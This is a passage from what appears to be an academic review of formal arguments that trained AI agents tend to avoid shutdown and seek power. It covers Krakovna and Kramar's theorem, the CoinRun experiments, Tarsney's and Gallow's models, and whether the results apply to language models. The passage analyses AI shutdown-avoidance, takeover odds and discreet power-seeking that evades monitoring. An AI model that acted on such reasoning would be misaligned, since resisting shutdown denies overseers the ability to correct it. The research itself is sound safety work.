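The same tendency to generalise can work in the developers' favour. In 2023 Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained dialogue models using feedback from a model that judged responses by a single written principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, although the principle does not mention power. Detailed lists of principles still gave better control over specific harms.

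In January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues intervened during pretraining instead, training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Similarly, when Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train for beneficial traits, behaviour improved well outside the training scenarios.

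If every reward function counted equally, one short principle should not determine the model's attitude to power, but it shifted many related attitudes together. These studies mostly measured what models say or choose in situations described to them, though, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' model behaved well in chat while misbehaving as an agent.

Anyone who uses the result about "most reward functions" to predict the goals of trained AI systems needs evidence that training runs with different ordinary rewards and random seeds produce varied goals, most of which make it useful to keep control. In the experiments so far, training errors have instead clustered around recognisable kinds of character. Critics of this prediction need to show that good values hold in long tasks where taking control would help, when the system has no sign that it is being tested, and after further reinforcement learning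 for capability.

Researchers could estimate the ratio w for one intervention at a time. They could train the same base model many times, each time on a different task reward, and also train half of the copies on written principles. Then they could try to shut down every copy halfway through a task and record which ones comply. If 25% of the ordinary copies complied and 90% of the copies trained on the principles did, the principles would have multiplied the odds of compliance by 27.

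## The extension to goals consistent with training

Turner and Tadepalli's count includes reward functions that training would have ruled out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to exclude these. They consider only goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training and find that, under six stated assumptions, most of these goals would lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a situation it has never encountered.

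### Probable and predictive objectives

The title refers to two tests that Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 theorem, wanted any definition of an AI system's "objective" to pass, since people often use a system's objective to argue about what it will do. The definition should be *probable*, meaning that there is a good argument that the systems we build will have an objective in this sense. It should also be *predictive*, meaning that if we know that a system has an objective, and how it behaved in training, we should be able to predict important parts of its behaviour in new situations.

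Shah could not find a definition of "objective" that was both predictive and probably true of neural networks. Defining it as a simple goal that the system pursues everywhere makes it predictive, but he saw no strong argument that neural networks have such a goal. Networks probably do have an objective if any reward function that explains their training behaviour counts, but many functions explain the same behaviour and imply different behaviour in new situations. Shah concluded that arguments from objectives make disaster plausible enough to justify work on preventing it, but don't justify confidence that it will happen.

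Krakovna and Kramar accept that nobody can tell which of these functions a network has learned. They suggest that most of the functions may still favor avoiding shutdown.

### CoinRun and the training-compatible goal set

The states of a finite MDP can be divided into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action in each visited state is optimal.

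Krakovna and Kramar illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

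Reaching the coin and reaching the end fit the training data equally well, so both goals are in the set. The set also contains much stranger goals, such as a reward function that favours the coin in every training level but favours standing still at the start whenever the coin is in the middle of a level.

### The proof

Suppose the trained agent enters a state it never visited in training. One action shuts it down. The others lead to more unvisited states, including some it can keep returning to, such as a room where it can stay. Let V be the expected number of visits to that room, where a visit on the first step counts as 1, on the second as γ, on the third as γ², and so on. No reward is negative, and the agent receives the reward for shutdown once, on the first step.

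If shutdown is optimal, its reward r(off) must be at least V × r(room), because the agent could have gone to the room. If V is greater than 1, r(off) is therefore greater than r(room), leaving aside ties at zero. Now swap the two rewards. Going to the room is worth at least V × r(off), while shutdown pays only r(room), and

V × r(off) > r(off) > r(room)

so shutdown is no longer optimal. Neither state appeared in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new reward function is still in the training-compatible set.

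With n such rooms, each goal that favours shutdown has n different partners that favour staying on. The counting argument for retargetable procedures then implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, which is 90% with nine rooms.

A room counts only if V is greater than 1. If the agent first reaches the room on the third step and then stays there,

V = γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … = γ²/(1 − γ)

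This is greater than 1 when γ² + γ > 1, which holds when γ is above about 0.62. The condition is stricter for rooms further away.

| Step on which the agent first reaches the room | γ must be above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

Suppose the agent can reach three of the nine rooms on the first step, three on the third and three on the tenth. The theorem then guarantees 75% at γ = 0.6, 86% at γ = 0.7 and 90% at γ = 0.9. So the assumption of a high discount rate is fairly mild for an agent that plans more than a few steps ahead. But γ here is the learned goal's discount rate, which may differ from the one in the training algorithm.

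The theorem assumes finitely many states, so an agent that stays on forever must eventually return to a state it has already visited. If the state includes a log that never stops growing, no state recurs, and the theorem's counting argument does not apply.

### If shutdown keeps paying

In the 2021 paper, an agent that shuts down collects the shutdown state's reward at every step, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's agent collects it only once. At γ = 0.9, staying in a room one step away is worth ten times the room's reward, so the one-time shutdown reward must be more than ten times the best room's reward for shutdown to be the better choice.

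The difference can reverse the result. Suppose an agent can either shut down or walk through two passages to a room where it can stay. One of these four states has a reward of 0 and the other three have a reward of 1.

| What shutdown pays | Arrangements that favour staying on | Arrangements that favour shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward once | 4 | 0 |
| Its reward at every step | 1 | 3 |

The second row has the same cause as the earlier Corridor result. It holds for every γ between 0 and 1, so the theorem is false under the 2021 convention.

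The proof still holds if the agent can reach each room on the first step, because staying in a room then has exactly the same structure as staying off. With nine such rooms and independent uniform rewards, shutdown is optimal with probability one in ten if it is rewarded at every step. If it is rewarded only once, the probability is about one in ten billion at γ = 0.9. For more distant rooms, the probability under a lasting shutdown reward approaches one in ten as γ approaches 1. A lasting shutdown reward therefore removes the guarantee for every orbit, but far-sighted agents still generally tend to avoid shutdown.

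Which convention is right depends on the goal. An agent whose goal is to score points in a game can't score any more once it is off. But if a security robot has learned the goal of keeping a door locked, the door stays locked after the robot shuts down. Rewarding shutdown only once leaves out this continuing satisfaction, and so assumes part of what the theorem is supposed to establish. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a third convention, in which the reward after shutdown is zero forever. Under this convention, if no reward is negative, no goal can strictly favour shutdown, so there is nothing left to prove by swapping.

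The assumption that no reward is negative matters because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. If every state has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9, staying on gives a discounted total of −10, while shutting down gives −1. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes earlier work on an agent whose rewards are all negative except for a zero at death, and which shuts itself down as soon as it can. If the agent keeps receiving the shutdown reward at every step, the assumption is unnecessary, since adding the same number to every reward changes the value of every future equally.

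### Separating the new situation from training

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent cannot return from the new state to any state it visited in training, so that every reward they swap belongs to an unvisited state. CoinRun meets this condition because a level with the coin in the middle never turns into one with the coin at the end.

In ordinary use, continuing to operate often doesn't take an agent into unfamiliar states. A coding agent that receives a shutdown notice halfway through a task could carry on working with files and tests much like those in its training. If it has learned to value passing tests, it has a reason to continue while some still fail, but not once they have all passed. Its behaviour in such cases depends on what it learned to value, so counting the possible rewards of unfamiliar states does little to predict it.

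The proof also requires that the agent could not have entered the new region *from* its training states, a condition Krakovna and Kramar do not list. Suppose an agent stayed at home throughout training, receiving a reward of 1 at every step. It could have left through a lobby with a reward of 0, and then either shut down for a single reward of 5 or moved into a room with a reward of 0. At γ = 0.9, staying at home is worth 10 and leaving is worth at most 5.05, so a goal with these rewards is consistent with the agent's behaviour.

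If the rewards of shutdown and the room are swapped, the room gives a reward of 5 at every step. Leaving home is then worth 41.5, so an agent with this goal would have left during training, and the goal is not training-compatible. Of the 12 ways to arrange these four rewards, only five fit the training behaviour. In the lobby, shutdown is better under two of them, the room is better under one, and the other two are ties. Shutdown is therefore better in most of the cases without a tie, even though the environment meets all the listed assumptions.

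The theorem can therefore be safely applied to a new situation that the agent could not reach during training. If the agent could have entered the situation during training but didn't, that is evidence against goals that would have made the situation very attractive.

### Choosing a goal at random

To turn a share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. Because there are infinitely many reward functions, "uniformly at random" needs a more precise definition. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, suggests bounding and rounding the rewards so that only finitely many reward functions remain.

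Thorstad mainly objects that the assumption makes training irrelevant to every unvisited state. In his example, a decent person who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time leaves it alone, because experience with other animals and other people's property carries over. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features such as theft, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He does accept that developers might improve safety by giving models more practice with shutdown requests.

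The CoinRun experiments support him. If training did not constrain behavior in unfamiliar levels, agents trained from different random starting points should go to different places when the coin moves. Langosco and colleagues found that they consistently made the same mistake.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Krakovna and others, 2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agents then went for coins anywhere in a level, although they had never seen one further left. Choosing uniformly among the goals consistent with training gives no reason to expect this. Some tasks need more varied training than others. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in a maze game to find cheese in the upper right corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

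The training method also affects which goal an agent learns. According to *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59% of the changed levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.5%, so most of these successes were probably accidental. A different algorithm continued learning in the changed levels without reward information and learned to go back for the coin.

Trained agents may still resist shutdown, since most useful tasks require an agent to be on. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how training can lead agents to seek resources. Their agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were half as many keys as chests. When there were instead twice as many, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. Keys had been scarce and useful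 throughout training, which explains this behaviour better than a random choice among goals compatible with training.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem still assumes optimality, although *The Veto Variable* describes the result as moving the idealisation "from optimality to training-compatibility". The theorem assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its learned goal among states it has never visited. The agent's skill must therefore carry over perfectly to the new situation, while its training does not constrain what it values there. In CoinRun, by contrast, both the skill of avoiding obstacles and the habit of running right carried over.

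### Turner's objection and Krakovna's reply

Turner objected to the first of the six assumptions, that the agent learns a goal at all. He told Krakovna in online comments that her assumptions fail for the networks he cared about, such as language models. He also repeated his complaint about calling reward functions "goals".

Krakovna agreed that learning a goal from the compatible set was a strong assumption. She said the work concerned standard reinforcement learning and was not meant to cover language models, though some version of the result might hold for fine-tuned ones. Turner at first saw no formal assumption that excluded language models. He later accepted one reason they might be excluded, that the theorem does not include the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model.

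They also disagreed about what having a goal requires. Turner pointed out that in CoinRun, the part of the network that chose actions and the part that predicted reward had learned different goals. Another commenter answered that a policy can be optimal for a reward function even if no part of the network represents that function. Krakovna agreed and said the representation could be implicit.

Turner's best evidence came from a network trained in the maze game with the cheese always in the top-right five-by-five corner. In new mazes, the network tended to head for that corner and sometimes went for the cheese. Nearly all the reward functions compatible with its training would have led it to do neither. Turner had predicted the behaviour from the informal idea that networks become motivated by things that accompanied reward in training.

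Krakovna conceded that the compatible set does not predict how a network generalises, but maintained that a tendency to seek power could still be predicted. Turner then said he had mixed up Shah's two terms. He accepted that power-seeking is *predictive* given the assumptions, but denied that the assumptions make it *probable*. The maze and CoinRun results support that denial.

Krakovna and Turner did not settle what should replace the assumptions. Krakovna suspected that the conclusion would hold for a network with several goals that become active in different contexts, as in Turner's shard theory, and she asked for a definition precise enough to check. Turner still expected such systems to show instrumental convergence, but thought the theorem was not a valid argument for it.

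### Smaller differences between training and use

In a later paper, Krakovna, Gunter and Liokumovich assume a small change in the environment instead of a complete break between training and use. They also reverse the question, asking whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will still do so in a similar one.

Their first result covers agents that nearly maximise a known reward function, so it doesn't assume that the goal is chosen at random. Suppose that in the original environment, every policy within 1 point of the optimum shuts down in fewer than 10 steps on average. If the new environment is similar enough, every policy within half a point of the new optimum shuts down in fewer than 11 steps on average, unless it "plays dead". Two environments are similar if they have nearly the same rewards and transitions, even if they have different numbers of states.

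An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave, such as a standby mode it can wake itself from. Gunter and colleagues prove that this exception is necessary. An arbitrarily small change can create such a state, and an agent that used to shut down may then never do so.

Gunter and colleagues' second result does not use a reward function. It applies to any fixed policy that responds smoothly to its input, and limits how much the probability of shutdown can fall when the input changes slightly. Both results allow an agent to resist shutdown for a while, as long as it eventually shuts down. They also say that their first result does not solve goal misgeneralization. Applying it requires knowing which reward function the agent is close to maximising, and in CoinRun that was not the training reward.

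## What the results predict once something is known about an agent's goals

Gunter and colleagues assume the reward function is known, while Turner and colleagues count reward functions as if nobody knew anything about the agent's goal. Real cases usually fall in between, because developers know something about what a system values.

Take the choice between shutdown and three other end states again, and suppose that all 24 ways of ranking them are equally likely.

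| What we know about the agent's ranking | Probability that it avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Shutdown is not its last choice | 67% |
| Shutdown is one of its top two choices | 50% |
| It prefers shutdown to two particular end states | 25% |

In the third row, the agent no longer avoids shutdown under a majority of rankings, and adding more alternatives does not change this. With a million other end states, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 99.9999% if we know nothing about its ranking, but only 50% if we know that shutdown is in its top two.

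If we instead know that the agent prefers even one of the other end states to shutdown, we can predict without a theorem that it will avoid shutdown.

### Tarsney's account of convergence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how much one can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He replaces the MDP with a finite decision tree. Some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, and every path ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximises expected utility. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery. Each position in the tree therefore has a set of available lotteries.

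The utility function is "randomly generated" if its probability distribution meets three conditions:

- Reassigning the same utilities among the outcomes never changes the probability, as in an orbit.
- Every region in the space of utility functions has some probability.
- The agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes.

Many distributions meet these conditions, including some where nearly every outcome is close to perfect and some where nearly every outcome is close to worthless. Tarsney calls a ranking of positions convergent only if it predicts the agent's choice under every such distribution. When the agent chooses between two positions, the ranking is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the other, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1.

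He then defines four ways in which position X can give an agent more power than position Y.

| Notion of power | Condition | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and more | strict |
| Interiority | all of Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's set | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries and more | weak |
| Permuted interiority | a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries lies strictly inside X's set | strict |

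With inclusion, the agent can never do worse at X than at Y. Some utility functions make one of the lotteries available only at X strictly best, and the agent breaks ties at random, so it chooses X more than half the time. Interiority is a more demanding condition, under which X always offers a slightly better lottery than the agent's favourite at Y, one that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Every agent that isn't indifferent to everything therefore prefers X, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

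Permuted inclusion is the closest to Turner and colleagues' condition, and Tarsney shows by example why it supports only the weak prediction. Every lottery in the example gives outcome C a 1/6 chance. Going up gives a 1/2 chance of A and 1/3 of B. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one that swaps those chances and one that gives a 1/6 chance of A and 2/3 of B. Going down therefore offers a relabelled copy of the lottery from going up, plus a second lottery. Agents that prefer A to B go up and those that prefer B go down, so the two choices are equally likely. The second lottery doesn't change this, because it appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

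Tarsney applies the first two notions to survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it more power by inclusion, and typically by interiority too. The claim about interiority seems too optimistic, because it requires the agent to be able to shift probability between any two outcomes. If some outcomes include rain tomorrow and others do not, an agent that cannot affect the weather has a set of lotteries with no interior.

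Free information also never removes a lottery from the agent's options, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney considers the case for money, energy and computing power weaker, because it relies on the assumption that they help with every possible end. He also accepts that real choices will rarely meet the conditions for inclusion or interiority, because most actions rule out some possibilities.

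### Why no notion of power ranks every option

Tarsney proves that no measure can both rank every pair of positions and predict what a random agent will choose.

Suppose there are four outcomes. At the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. At the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. Here is the best expected utility at each position for two kinds of agent.

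| Utilities of the four outcomes | Rule one out | Make one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that finds only one outcome bad will choose the first position, which better protects against that outcome, while an agent that finds only one outcome good will choose the second, which gives a better chance of reaching it. A random agent will therefore almost certainly choose the first position if nearly all the probability is on agents of the first kind, and the second if nearly all of it is on agents of the second kind. Whether a complete ranking puts one position above the other or ranks them equal, some permitted distribution contradicts it.

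POWER gives every state a number, but only relative to a chosen distribution of reward functions. If the four utilities are independent and uniform, the two positions tie at an average of 0.6 each.

### Agents that could gain near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's utility function, no position is better than absolute power, and a position that comes close is nearly as attractive. He expects convergence to help us predict relatively little in a world of many competing powers, where no agent can realistically hope for that much power.

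To test this, let v be the agent's expected utility if it leaves things as they are, f its utility if it tries to take control and fails, and q its chance of success. Success has utility 1. The agent should try if q + (1 − q)f is greater than v. If v and f are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this holds with probability (1 + q)/2, which is 95% when q is 90% but only 55% when q is 10%. So for an agent we know nothing about, Tarsney is right that a good chance of success makes the prediction much stronger.

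Now suppose we know how satisfied the agent is with its present prospects.

| Agent | v | f | Tries only if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, with a lot to lose | 0.95 | 0 | 95% |
| Satisfied, with little to lose | 0.95 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Dissatisfied | 0.01 | 0 | 1% |

An agent that wants to fix a bug and has the tools to do so belongs in the first row if failure means someone switches it off. One that wants to make as many paperclips as physically possible belongs in the last row, since anything it can achieve by ordinary means is tiny compared with what it could do with the whole planet. Tarsney allows for exceptions where the agent's prospects are already very good or seeking power has very serious downsides. These exceptions could cover most agents with limited tasks, so we still need to know something about an agent's goals even when it has the prospect of near-absolute power.

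### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from ignorance of the agent's goals but finds less convergence. His agent has a degree of desire for each way the world could turn out. He assumes that we expect no world to satisfy the agent better than any other, that our probabilities for how strongly it desires a world are symmetric around the average, and that learning how strongly it desires some worlds gives us no information about the rest.

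If the agent must choose between two acts, it is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever their consequences. This is compatible with Turner and colleagues' results, because the agent prefers shutdown to any given one of the three other end states half the time, but to all three only a quarter of the time.

With more than two acts, or with several choices in a row, Gallow finds three biases.

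If desires are normally distributed, the first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain result and two others each lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. The certain act is best about 40% of the time, and each of the others about 30%. Averaging over several worlds pulls an act's expected value towards the middle, where it is less likely to be the best. For the same reason, the certain act is also the most likely to be the worst.

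The second bias is towards keeping one's present desires. An agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will certainly choose the first prize. If the values of the three results are independent and identically distributed, the agent keeps its desires two times out of three, because doing so gives it the better of two results instead of a single one. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, so even this bias is contested.

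The third is towards choices that lead to more choices. If an agent can take one of ten prizes, offered one per day, it takes the first only 10% of the time.

The last bias is the closest to Turner and colleagues' result about keeping options open, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards survival. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent that commits to the best plan is more likely to play. With two rounds on offer and normally distributed desires, it plays the first round about 64% of the time.

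The example works because the safe option leaves only one outcome, whereas in Turner and colleagues' environments it is usually shutdown that does.

Gallow's results support only one of the five items on Bostrom's list, the preservation of goals. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. An agent that enhances its own mind could even leave more to chance, since it may not know what it will choose afterwards. In online comments on a draft, Gallow accepted that the bias towards more choices and the bias against chance can conflict, and said he had no idea which would be stronger in the case under discussion.

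### Caring about how an outcome came about

The other main difference between Gallow's results and the MDP results is that his agent can care about how it brings about an outcome. In what he calls a "grand world" decision, the description of each possible world includes what the agent did, so no world could result from two different acts. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π, for example, might prefer not to interrupt its work to turn people into computers. Gallow thinks real decisions are of this kind. In an MDP with rewards on states, the route to a state matters only through the rewards collected on the way.

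This also affects Tarsney's results, because in a grand world decision no lottery that is available after one act is available after another, so inclusion and interiority never hold. Permuted interiority also fails, because each act gives zero probability to every world that only the other act could produce. Only permuted inclusion can still hold, and its prediction is weak. Absolute power is also impossible, because an agent that has taken control can no longer bring about a world in which it never took control.

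Tarsney suggests that if an agent cares about its own actions and we know nothing else about it, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. This assumption is reasonable for a random agent but not for one that developers have trained to dislike taking control.

Gallow assumes that an agent values each possible history independently, which removes convergence that most ordinary goals would produce. Suppose gathering tools first raises an agent's chance of winning a prize from 50% to 90%. There are four possible histories, since the agent may or may not gather tools and may or may not win. If it values the four independently, it has a 50% chance of gathering tools. If it wants the prize and doesn't care how it gets it, it always gathers them. People mostly give AI systems tasks in which the result matters more than how the system achieves it, as in the second case.

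*The Veto Variable* makes a similar reply about survival. Like Omohundro's chess machine, an agent whose goal takes time to achieve has a reason to stay switched on, whatever random agents would tend to do. The reply is sound, but it relies on knowing the agent's particular goal instead of counting possible goals. It also applies only until the agent finishes its task.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

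Thorstad argues that Bostrom's thesis runs together two claims, and that arguments for catastrophe need a third:

- Goal Realization: certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Even the first claim needs care, because arguments like Bostrom's depend on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*.

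The second claim does not follow from the first, because pursuing something useful can mean giving up something the agent values more. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He argues that expecting a superintelligent system to face only small drawbacks in such pursuits assumes something about its desires, since a drawback is something the agent doesn't want.

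Thorstad illustrates the third claim with bank robbery. He has plenty of uses for the money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that states seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

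How much an agent must value people keeping control in order not to take it depends on how much it would gain by taking it. Suppose an agent expects a 95% chance of finishing its task, and taking control would raise this to 99.9%. It refrains if it values people keeping control at least 5% as much as finishing the task. But if taking control would let it achieve a million times as much, and its utility grows in proportion, it must value people keeping control about a million times as much as everything it could achieve otherwise. Thorstad calls the second case "rapid swamping". He accepts that it would be dangerous, but thinks the claim that developers will build such agents needs an argument.

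### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting". He says the argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems will try to disempower humanity, whereas the theorem is about whether they will avoid shutdown. In his view, shutdown avoidance comes in mostly later in that argument, as a reply to the suggestion of switching off a system that is already trying to take over.

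He considers two ways to close the gap. The first is that an agent might take resources to keep its options open, but disempowering people might leave it with fewer options. Gallow suggests that a world without people could involve fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. The second appeals to POWER itself, but Thorstad points out that an agent might seek POWER to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

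This is a fair criticism of any argument that infers human disempowerment directly from the theorem, but shutdown avoidance still matters. A system that has a mildly wrong goal and blocks its off switch prevents people from correcting the mistake, even if it is not trying to control anyone.

Turner and colleagues conceded that they did not know when POWER-seeking disempowers others. They cited earlier experiments in two-player games, in which an agent that minimised a human's empowerment behaved as an adversary, while agents that maximised it were helpful. But the researchers in those experiments chose whether the agent would minimise or maximise the human's empowerment, which is what a theory of disempowerment would need to predict.

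### POWER with several agents

Jacob Stavrianos, whom Turner supervised, extended the definition to games in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. He defines a player's POWER as the reward it could get by responding as well as possible to the other players' strategies, averaged over the goals it might have. His theorem covers games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only if every player is playing a best response to the others.

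As players stop making mistakes, their opponents lose the chance to exploit them. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 if the coins match, and the other wins 1 if they don't. If both always show heads, each could guarantee a win by responding to the other's choice, so their POWER adds up to 2. If both choose at random, neither can do better than 1/2 on average, and the total falls to 1.

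One reader found the result fairly obvious. Turner replied that he had at first disbelieved it because he expected total POWER to be constant. An important limitation is that the theorem assumes the players' interests are opposed. Stavrianos suspected that players with identical rewards could all have maximum POWER at once, but had not proved it. Tarsney describes a group ordering pizza in which everyone would accept anyone else's suggestion, so each person has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's.

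In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) studied goals that are unrelated rather than opposed. They placed a simulated human and a simulated AI in a 31-cell maze. The human first learned the best policy for each of many reward functions while alone. Harris and Suo then fixed those policies and trained the AI in the human's presence, with rewards independent of the human's. They calculated both agents' POWER for every combination of positions and measured the correlation between the two.

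| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

In all four cases, positions that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less. When the far-sighted agents could not share a cell, the AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

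This is a clear example of conflict without hostile goals, but the set-up makes conflict likely. Each agent's reward depends on where both of them are, so the AI can spoil the human's plans just by standing in the wrong place. The human also learned its policies alone and cannot adapt to the AI. If the two agents always had the same rewards, their POWER would be the same in every position. Whether one agent's POWER reduces the other's therefore depends on how their goals are related, which counting one agent's possible goals does not show.

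### The default when nobody can verify alignment

Tarsney explains why a tendency to seek power among random agents might still matter. If agents have this tendency by default, developers have to remove it, and it may be hard to be confident before deployment that they have succeeded. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

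*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect that power-seeking will be hard to train away. Developers could penalise it whenever they observe it. But power often helps a system get results that earn reward, so training might reward the system for seeking power discreetly or where nobody is monitoring it closely.

How much the default matters depends on how well developers can test whether an agent would resist shutdown. Suppose every agent that would accept shutdown passes a test, as do some that would resist it. The table gives the probability that an agent that passes would resist shutdown, for two defaults.

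| Resisting agents that pass | If 75% resist by default | If 10% resist by default |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 23% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 9% |

If we have a good test of a system's goals, it matters little which default we start from. With a poor test, our answer stays close to that default, so the defenders are right that the default matters most when nobody can verify a system's goals. But they then need a default that is probable for trained systems, and counting random goals does not provide one. Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random, and he is unsure whether alignment will be hard.

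## Whether the results are well-defined for language models

The theorems start from a list of states, a list of actions and a number for each state. For a robot in a building, the states and actions are fairly obvious. A language model only receives and produces text, and there are at least three ways to describe what it does as a decision problem.

| Description | State | Action | Terminal state |
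|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | the text so far | the next token | a finished text |
| Turn by turn | the conversation so far | a whole reply | the end of the conversation |
| Through tools | the files, computers and people the model can affect, most of them out of its sight | a command or message | a submitted task, a time limit or a shutdown |

### Token by token

Two papers together define the first description as a complete MDP. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training language models, defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each action as adding one token to the text. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) defines the terminal states and the reward. A text that contains the end marker is a terminal state because it never changes again. The reward, a score for whether a summary follows from its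 source, comes only at that point or when the text reaches a length limit.

The following application of the theorems to a language model is an original derivation, not a published result. Suppose a model's vocabulary consists of two ordinary tokens, A and B, and an end marker, and the model can write at most three ordinary tokens. There are then 15 possible finished texts: one with no ordinary tokens, two with one, four with two and eight with three.

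Every token makes the text longer, so no unfinished text ever recurs. Seven possible finished texts begin with A and seven with B. Swapping the first letter turns one set into the other, so in every orbit exactly as many reward functions favour A as favour B. The same is true of any two continuing tokens later in the text. The theorem can therefore rank only stopping against continuing. The following figures assume that the rewards for finished texts are independent and uniform.

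| Tokens written | Finished texts still possible | Probability that stopping now is best | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 6.7% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 7 | 14.3% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 0.5 |

Stopping immediately is best with probability 1/15. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 100 tokens, that probability falls to about 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰, and the best text runs to the limit 99.999% of the time.

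Trained models nevertheless stop after one sentence when one sentence is enough, because the texts they learned from come to an end and graders rarely give a correct answer more credit for padding. The rewards people use for text are very different from independent draws.

Continuing to write is also not power in any ordinary sense. A model that writes out a server password loses exactly as much POWER as one that writes a comma. The end marker finishes one text, and the network is then ready for the next prompt. Nobody in this MDP can switch the model off, because the next state depends only on the token the model chooses.

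The theorem about average reward holds here, and so does Turner and Tadepalli's version, with a margin of 14 to 1. If unfinished texts can also have rewards, the 2021 result for every discount rate does not cover the choice between stopping and continuing, because a model that writes A before stopping must pass through an unfinished text, like the robot in the Corridor. Krakovna and Kramar's proof also fails, because it requires states whose reward the agent can collect repeatedly, and a finished text receives reward only once in training.

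### Turn by turn

*CPGD* also gives a simpler description of a single exchange, in which the whole reply is one action and the episode then ends. If the reward comes only at the end, the best replies are the same as before. But each reply now leads straight to its own end state, so the model never chooses between stopping and keeping its options open. Every reply, including the empty one, is still best with probability 1/15.

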